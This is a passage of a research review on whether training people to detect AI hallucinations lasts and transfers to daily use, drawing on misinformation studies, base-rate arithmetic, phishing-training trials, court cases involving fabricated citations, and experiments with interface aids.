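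### A month of help from an AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn from a chatbot that gives feedback by discussing every judgement they make. The study, at the MIT Media Lab, followed 67 people over four weeks. They judged news headlines with pictures, some real and some AI-generated, so this is again indirect evidence about hallucinations.

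Each person took part in sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, they first judged four news items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and could search the web. The chatbot agreed when they were right and tried to persuade them of the right answer when they were wrong. They then judged the same items again and finally judged new ones without help.

Accuracy was 21 percentage points higher after the conversations than before them. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4, with almost all of the decline on fake items. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7.

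The starting scores are the better measure of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since the last conversation. They show no sign of learning, but they do not establish that people became worse either. The steeper decline at the end of the sessions could come from short-term reliance on the chatbot, fatigue after about 40 minutes, or boredom with a task people were doing for the third time. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have a group that judged the same items for a month without AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

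Help at the moment of judgement might not build skill, for several reasons. The chatbot did the searching and comparing, so the participants mainly practised agreeing with it. One participant wrote in week 4 that the chatbot had checked the stories across sources, "so I was fairly passive in this process". Participants also had little reason to keep checking the chatbot's answers, because the researchers had removed the six items that their system got wrong. And people can easily mistake the chatbot's success for their own. About a quarter of the participants came to believe over the month that it was teaching them to spot false news.

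Like Rani's participants, Leder's made a judgement before receiving a correction, so the order cannot explain why only Leder's improved. Leder's exercise gave short verdicts on a dozen posts, after the game had taught people what to look for. Rani's chatbot instead gave long arguments about four items, often based on web searches that participants did not do themselves.

The style of conversation may matter too. When the chatbot asked guiding questions about fake items, people tended to do somewhat worse during the conversation but better on their own afterwards (r = 0.29, p = .047). The researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so a correlation this weak could be a coincidence. A tutor on hallucinations could still reasonably try this approach, for example by asking a learner where she would look up a citation before telling her that it is false.

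### How long trials with AI output have waited

Most trials of warnings or training with AI output have tested people within minutes. This table gives the delays in the trials most relevant to hallucinations.

| Trial | What people did | Delay before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Saw a warning with every answer | None |
| Spearing and colleagues | Read why AI can be wrong, then an AI-written article | About a minute after the article |
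| Puppart and Aru | Read about ChatGPT's errors | Minutes |
| Li and colleagues | Made mistakes, then had a lesson | Same session of two and a half hours |
| Clerc and colleagues | Practised in a workshop | Two days |

The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained group, so the longest controlled comparison here comes from the pupils in the French workshop and covers only two days. In the climate experiment, the effect had already halved after eight days.

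Judging by the misinformation studies, people trained to spot hallucinations probably won't do much better than they did on the day of the training unless they practice more. Researchers who want to know how long the training lasts should test different people at each delay, because taking a test may reinforce the lesson. Trainers want that reinforcement, so they should add a short quiz that includes plenty of true answers and gives feedback.

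The published rates of loss may not apply to checking an AI's answers. Participants in the climate study had to remember a fact and the flaws in one argument, and those in the video studies had to recognise emotional wording. Someone checking an AI's answer has to carry out a procedure. With enough practice, this might become a habit and last longer than the memory of a fact. But people can also abandon a procedure they still remember because it is tedious, as some of the high-school students may have done when they had ten links to check.

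Hallucinations also change after training ends. The high-school students' lesson about outdated knowledge is much less useful with a model that searches the web before it answers. Likewise, a learner may have practised checking whether cited articles exist, but six months later her chatbot may cite real articles and misreport what they say. She would then do worse on a new test even if she had forgotten nothing.

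A trial could distinguish forgetting from this kind of ageing. Researchers would save answers from the model used in training and, six months later, test trained and untrained people on a mix of these and answers from a current model. If the trained group still does better on the old answers but not on the new ones, they have kept the skill and the errors have changed. If they have lost their advantage on both, they have probably forgotten the lesson or stopped applying it. The trial needs an untrained group because newer errors may be harder for everyone.

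If half of an average inoculation effect remained at the later test, researchers would again need about 340 people per group for such a trial. If half the participants dropped out, as in the text and game experiments, they would have to start with about 680 per group.

Learners who have forgotten how to check a citation need a booster session to practise it again, and the old examples will do. But if their chatbot now makes different errors, the booster needs examples from the current model and perhaps a different check. The boosters in the misinformation studies dealt only with forgetting, since the techniques they taught had not changed in the meantime.

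## Why might trained users miss hallucinations in daily use, and what helps then?

Users can remember their training well and still miss a hallucination, because nobody tells them when to use it in daily life. People in an experiment know they are there to judge answers, many of which are false. A lawyer using a chatbot to write a brief wants to finish it, and most of what the chatbot tells her is true. Test results therefore probably overstate how many errors trained users will catch at work.

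### A task to finish

Blanchard and colleagues point out that people usually use an airline's or a hospital's chatbot to get something done, not to judge the chatbot. They cite research by Clare and Levine that found, as truth-default theory predicts, that people seldom wondered unprompted whether a cooperative speaker was telling the truth. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people have limited time and attention, so they may accept a model's output without checking it when a task demands more than they can process.

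An experiment by Liu and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues summarise, came fairly close to ordinary use. The 77 participants solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model, and the researchers had slipped plausible misinformation into its answers. The participants who relied most on the model often copied whole paragraphs without first trying to understand the task. They also hesitated over misinformation but accepted it anyway, so more suspicion alone would not have been enough to protect them.

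Being watched may also make people check more. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first asked 16 people to think aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT, then ran an online experiment with 308 others. The rate of clicking on sources was 63.8% in the first study and 25.8% in the second. But the studies differed in other ways too, for example because the first group could hold a conversation with the chatbot and the researchers had suggested asking it for sources. Blanchard and colleagues note that field studies of how people respond to hallucinations are rare, so the size of the gap between tests and daily use is unknown.

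### When errors are rare

Suppose a trained user flags an answer whenever she suspects it enough to check it. She flags 60% of false answers and 15% of true ones, which are her hit and false-alarm rates, H and F. If p is the share of answers that are false, then:

share of flags that are right = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The table shows what happens with 100 answers.

| | 30% of answers false | 2% of answers false |
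|---|---|---|
| False answers she flags | 18 | 1.2 |
| True answers she flags | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| Share of flags that are right | 63% | 7.5% |

Her ability is the same in both columns, with a d-prime of about 1.29. But in the second column she makes about 13 checks for each error she finds, and she may reasonably decide that checking is a waste of time. The 2% rate is only an illustration, since real rates vary with the task and can be even lower. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a test in which ChatGPT invented 0.6% of references on scientific topics with an established consensus. At that rate, only about 1 in 50 of her flags would be right.

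Suppose a course makes her more suspicious and raises both flag rates by ten points, to 70% and 25%. If 2% of answers contain errors, she catches 0.2 more errors per 100 answers and makes 9.8 more needless checks, or 49 for each extra error caught. If 30% contain errors, she catches three more and makes seven more needless checks. The course could therefore look worthwhile in an experiment where errors are common but achieve almost nothing at work, where they are rare.

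Whether 49 checks are too many depends on the stakes. At two minutes each, they would take more than an hour and a half. A lawyer who risks a $5,000 fine may accept that, but someone who wants to know when a film came out will not. Training the user to recognise true answers could help more. If she still flagged 60% of false answers but only 5% of true ones, her needless checks would fall from 14.7 to 4.9, and about 20% of the answers she flagged would be false.

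The calculation assumes that she keeps flagging 60% of false answers as they become rarer. Research on visual search, which is only indirect evidence here, suggests that she may not. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

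Later experiments by Wolfe's team indicated that people could still tell a tool from other objects, but mainly became quicker to conclude that nothing was there. Their threshold moved, while their d-prime stayed much the same. If the user's threshold rose by half a standard deviation, she would flag about 40% of false answers and 6% of true ones. She would avoid more than eight needless checks per 100 answers, but miss more of the few remaining errors. Wolfe's team also found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback partly remedied the problem by helping people keep a better threshold when targets became rare again.

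Automation researchers describe a similar problem, called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. As a system becomes more reliable, people depend on it more, so its failures do more damage. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin cite this effect in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* as one reason to study chatbots. Better models may therefore hallucinate less while making people less likely to notice each hallucination.

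### Phishing training at a health system

The closest large workplace comparison is a study of phishing training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees during their ordinary work. They concluded that the annual security course and the exercises built into the simulations offered limited value.

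Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short* that training lowered phishing failures by just 1.7%. How recently people had completed the annual course had no significant relationship with failure. Ariana Mirian, one of the researchers, said in KPBS's *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn’t work* (2025) that people who had just taken the course were as likely to click as people who had taken it up to a year before. Because the overall effect was small, it is more likely that the course had little benefit to begin with than that its benefit lasted all year.

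Some earlier studies had found large improvements and others none. Many were laboratory tests, which Christian Dameff, another of the researchers, described to SC Media as "test 'em, train 'em, test 'em again". Most trials of hallucination training are similar, although some test people only once.

Phishing emails are designed to deceive, and a single click counts as a failure, whereas a chatbot user can still check a false answer before acting on it. But she asked for the answer and wants to use it, so she may be less wary of it than of an unexpected email. Failure rates on fake emails do not show whether training made employees more likely to ignore genuine ones. The trial can't predict how well hallucination training would work, but it is a good reason to doubt that gains in a test will carry over to a busy office.

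### What the court cases can show

When lawyers and litigants miss hallucinations and a court notices, they leave a public record. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about such cases. According to the software vendor Vaquill AI, it listed 2,184 cases worldwide, including 1,492 in the United States, when he updated it on 10 October 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports a total of about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, about 90% of which courts had decided that year. The total therefore tripled in less than ten months.

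After the first widely publicised case in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison hoped that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) calls this naive. The growing number of cases in the database shows that publicity did not end the problem, but we cannot tell whether publicity or training reduced it, because the database does not show how many court filings involved AI.

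Suppose people use AI for 10,000 filings in one year, and 100 of them lead to a case. If they use it for 40,000 filings the next year and training halves the risk per filing, the number of cases still doubles to 200. Rising use is a realistic assumption. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

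The database also leaves out cases where training worked, since a lawyer who finds a fake citation before filing never appears in it. Judges and opposing lawyers may be looking harder for errors than they did in 2023, which would raise the count even if lawyers had not become more careless. The table in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* has columns for the party, the AI tool, the kind of hallucination and the penalty, but none for training. According to Hicks, most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Few of these people are likely to have attended a law firm's course.

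Counts also depend on which cases the compiler includes. The 100 cases in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* include suspected as well as confirmed ones.

Single cases can show how a trained person fails, though not how often. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. He filed a brief that cited real cases but included quotations that did not exist, so checking that the cases were real would not have revealed the error. When he learned of it, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct his misstatements about the rulings. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

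### Help beside the answer

If users forget to check a chatbot's answers or find checking too much work, designers can add aids that help users as they read. Four experiments tested such aids on people who had not been trained to spot errors. The evidence is fairly direct because participants judged AI answers, but the researchers produced the false answers on purpose and included far more of them than people usually encounter.

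Kim and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly. Each participant answered eight of them after seeing an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both, and some with neither.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and two photographs of jars of beans to count. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw a disclaimer that told them to verify the information. Another saw uncertainty highlighting, which coloured the words the model had given a low probability.

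Pak and colleagues gave 120 students a 30-question quiz with a chatbot that hallucinated on nine of the questions. For some students, the chatbot's answers included polite phrases such as "with respect". The table shows how often people in these three experiments accepted the AI's answer with and without each aid.

| Aid | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sources, no explanation | 78.2% to 68.2% | 67.2% to 73.4% |
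| Sources, with an explanation | 82.8% to 76.9% | 78.2% to 79.9% |
| Visible inconsistency in the explanation | 83.3% to 69.7% | Not tested |
| Disclaimer (logic questions) | 56% to 44% | 66% to 71% |
| Uncertainty highlighting (logic questions) | 56% to 38% | 66% to 52% |
| Polite style (estimated) | 83% to 67% | 91% to 89% |

Sources helped with both right and wrong answers, so they did more than make people suspicious. They helped less when the answer also had an explanation, as most chatbot answers do. Explanations without sources made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

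Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time when they clicked, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but did not click. More careful people may have clicked more, so clicking may not have caused the whole difference. Even after clicking, people usually gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant sources could make a false answer look well supported.

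People can notice an inconsistency without looking anything up. One of Theta's answers, for example, put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted about 70% of such answers, a lower share than for wrong answers with a consistent explanation. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the particular questions may account for some of the difference. No right answer had an inconsistent explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether people would reject a right answer because of a careless slip in its explanation.

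The disclaimer was the only aid in Bo and colleagues' experiment that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and it did so only on the logic questions. General warnings did worse in most of the earlier experiments. The disclaimer may have done better because participants had already worked out their own answer and could compare it with the advice. Bo and colleagues suggest showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely, so that people don't learn to ignore it.

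Highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. People also seemed to follow good advice less often with it, but that change was not significant (p = .1). A model's uncertainty about a word is a poor guide to whether a statement is true, because the model may give two synonyms similar probabilities and a false date a high one. On the bean-counting task, neither aid significantly improved this balance between rejecting wrong answers and following good advice.

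The figures for the polite chatbot are estimates. Pak and colleagues report that students with the neutral chatbot chose the hallucinated answer 25% of the time and the right AI answer 64% of the time, compared with 20% and 62% for students with the polite one. These are almost certainly shares of all 30 questions. Students with the neutral chatbot got 68% of the quiz right. If they had followed only 64% of its right answers, they would have needed to get about 77% of the other questions right to reach that score, but students without AI averaged 39%. Dividing the reported figures by the share of questions with each kind of AI answer gives the percentages in the table. On this reading, politeness helped more than the modest improvement Pak and colleagues describe.

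It is less clear that politeness was the reason. A chatbot rewrote the answers to make them polite, and one false answer about the architect of Hearst Castle ended with the claim that his role "warrants polite further inquiry". Odd wording like this could make readers suspicious. Students with the polite chatbot also found the task more mentally demanding, which suggests they read more closely. As Pak and colleagues acknowledge, the effect may come from novelty and could wear off.

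Showing search results next to an answer saves the reader a click. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of search results with 560 people, who each rated nine answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three answers were true, three contained minor hallucinations and three contained major ones. One group saw three Google results beside each answer, another had to search for themselves, and a control group did neither.

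| Average rating | No search results | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search significantly lowered the ratings of false answers, but only people's own searches raised the ratings of true ones. The quality of the results does not explain this difference, because about 91% of results contained a correct answer in both groups. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people distrust a chatbot's evidence when it supports the chatbot's own answer. However, the people who searched for themselves had to upload a screenshot of their results, whereas most of Kim's participants never clicked a link when doing so was optional. Even with the results in view, people rated minor hallucinations above the middle of the scale.

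An aid's effect on right answers matters most when errors are rare. Suppose people saw 100 answers, two of them wrong, and their acceptance rates changed as they did on the logic questions. With highlighting, they would accept about 0.4 fewer wrong answers and about 14 fewer right ones. With the disclaimer, they would accept about 0.2 fewer wrong answers and about five more right ones, though that increase was not significant in the experiment. An aid that seems stronger in a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers can therefore be worse for daily use.

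### Training and aids together

These four experiments cannot show how trained people would use the aids. The later trial with physicians tested cues on trained people but had no untrained group for comparison. The closest evidence on combining training with aids is indirect. An inoculation video and an accuracy prompt improved people's judgement of news headlines only when they appeared together. Combining inoculation with debunking also worked best against misleading AI-written articles.

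Bo and colleagues suggest that more training could teach people to interpret highlighting, and Pak and colleagues recommend a polite style alongside warnings. Blanchard and colleagues call for research on which kinds of training, interface support and feedback help people recognise riskier content over repeated use.

Training could teach people how to use an aid. Someone who has practised checking citations knows to open the link and compare the page with the claim. Several of Kim's participants instead took the presence of sources as a sign of credibility. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people accepted fewer of its answers if it cited sources, yet their average confidence in their own answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. A trained user might also notice that an explanation contradicts itself, or remember that a word without highlighting can still be false.

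Aids could in turn make a trained habit easier to keep. Months after the course, when a user may have forgotten much of it, a visible source reminds her to check and makes checking faster. Automatic checks could save even more effort. Hicks describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project that check AI's legal work against real court records. If a tool looks up every citation, a lawyer loses almost no time to needless checks and can focus on whether the rulings support her argument. But she might also stop looking for errors that the tool does not cover, such as the invented quotations in Brinsa's example.

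A trial could separate these effects by comparing four groups: training only, an aid only, both, and neither. It would need to record which answers people checked, whether they found the errors, and how many right answers they rejected. Realistic error rates would make the trial slow. Each student in Pak's experiment saw nine hallucinations in 30 questions, but if only 2% of answers contained hallucinations, each student would have to read about 450 answers to see nine.

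Researchers could instead plant a few errors in a workplace chatbot, as Ho and colleagues did with fake emails. Immediate feedback on each error would give employees regular practice, like the short bursts of practice that helped people find rare tools. The system would have to reveal every planted error before anyone could use it, or a false citation from the trial might end up in a real brief.
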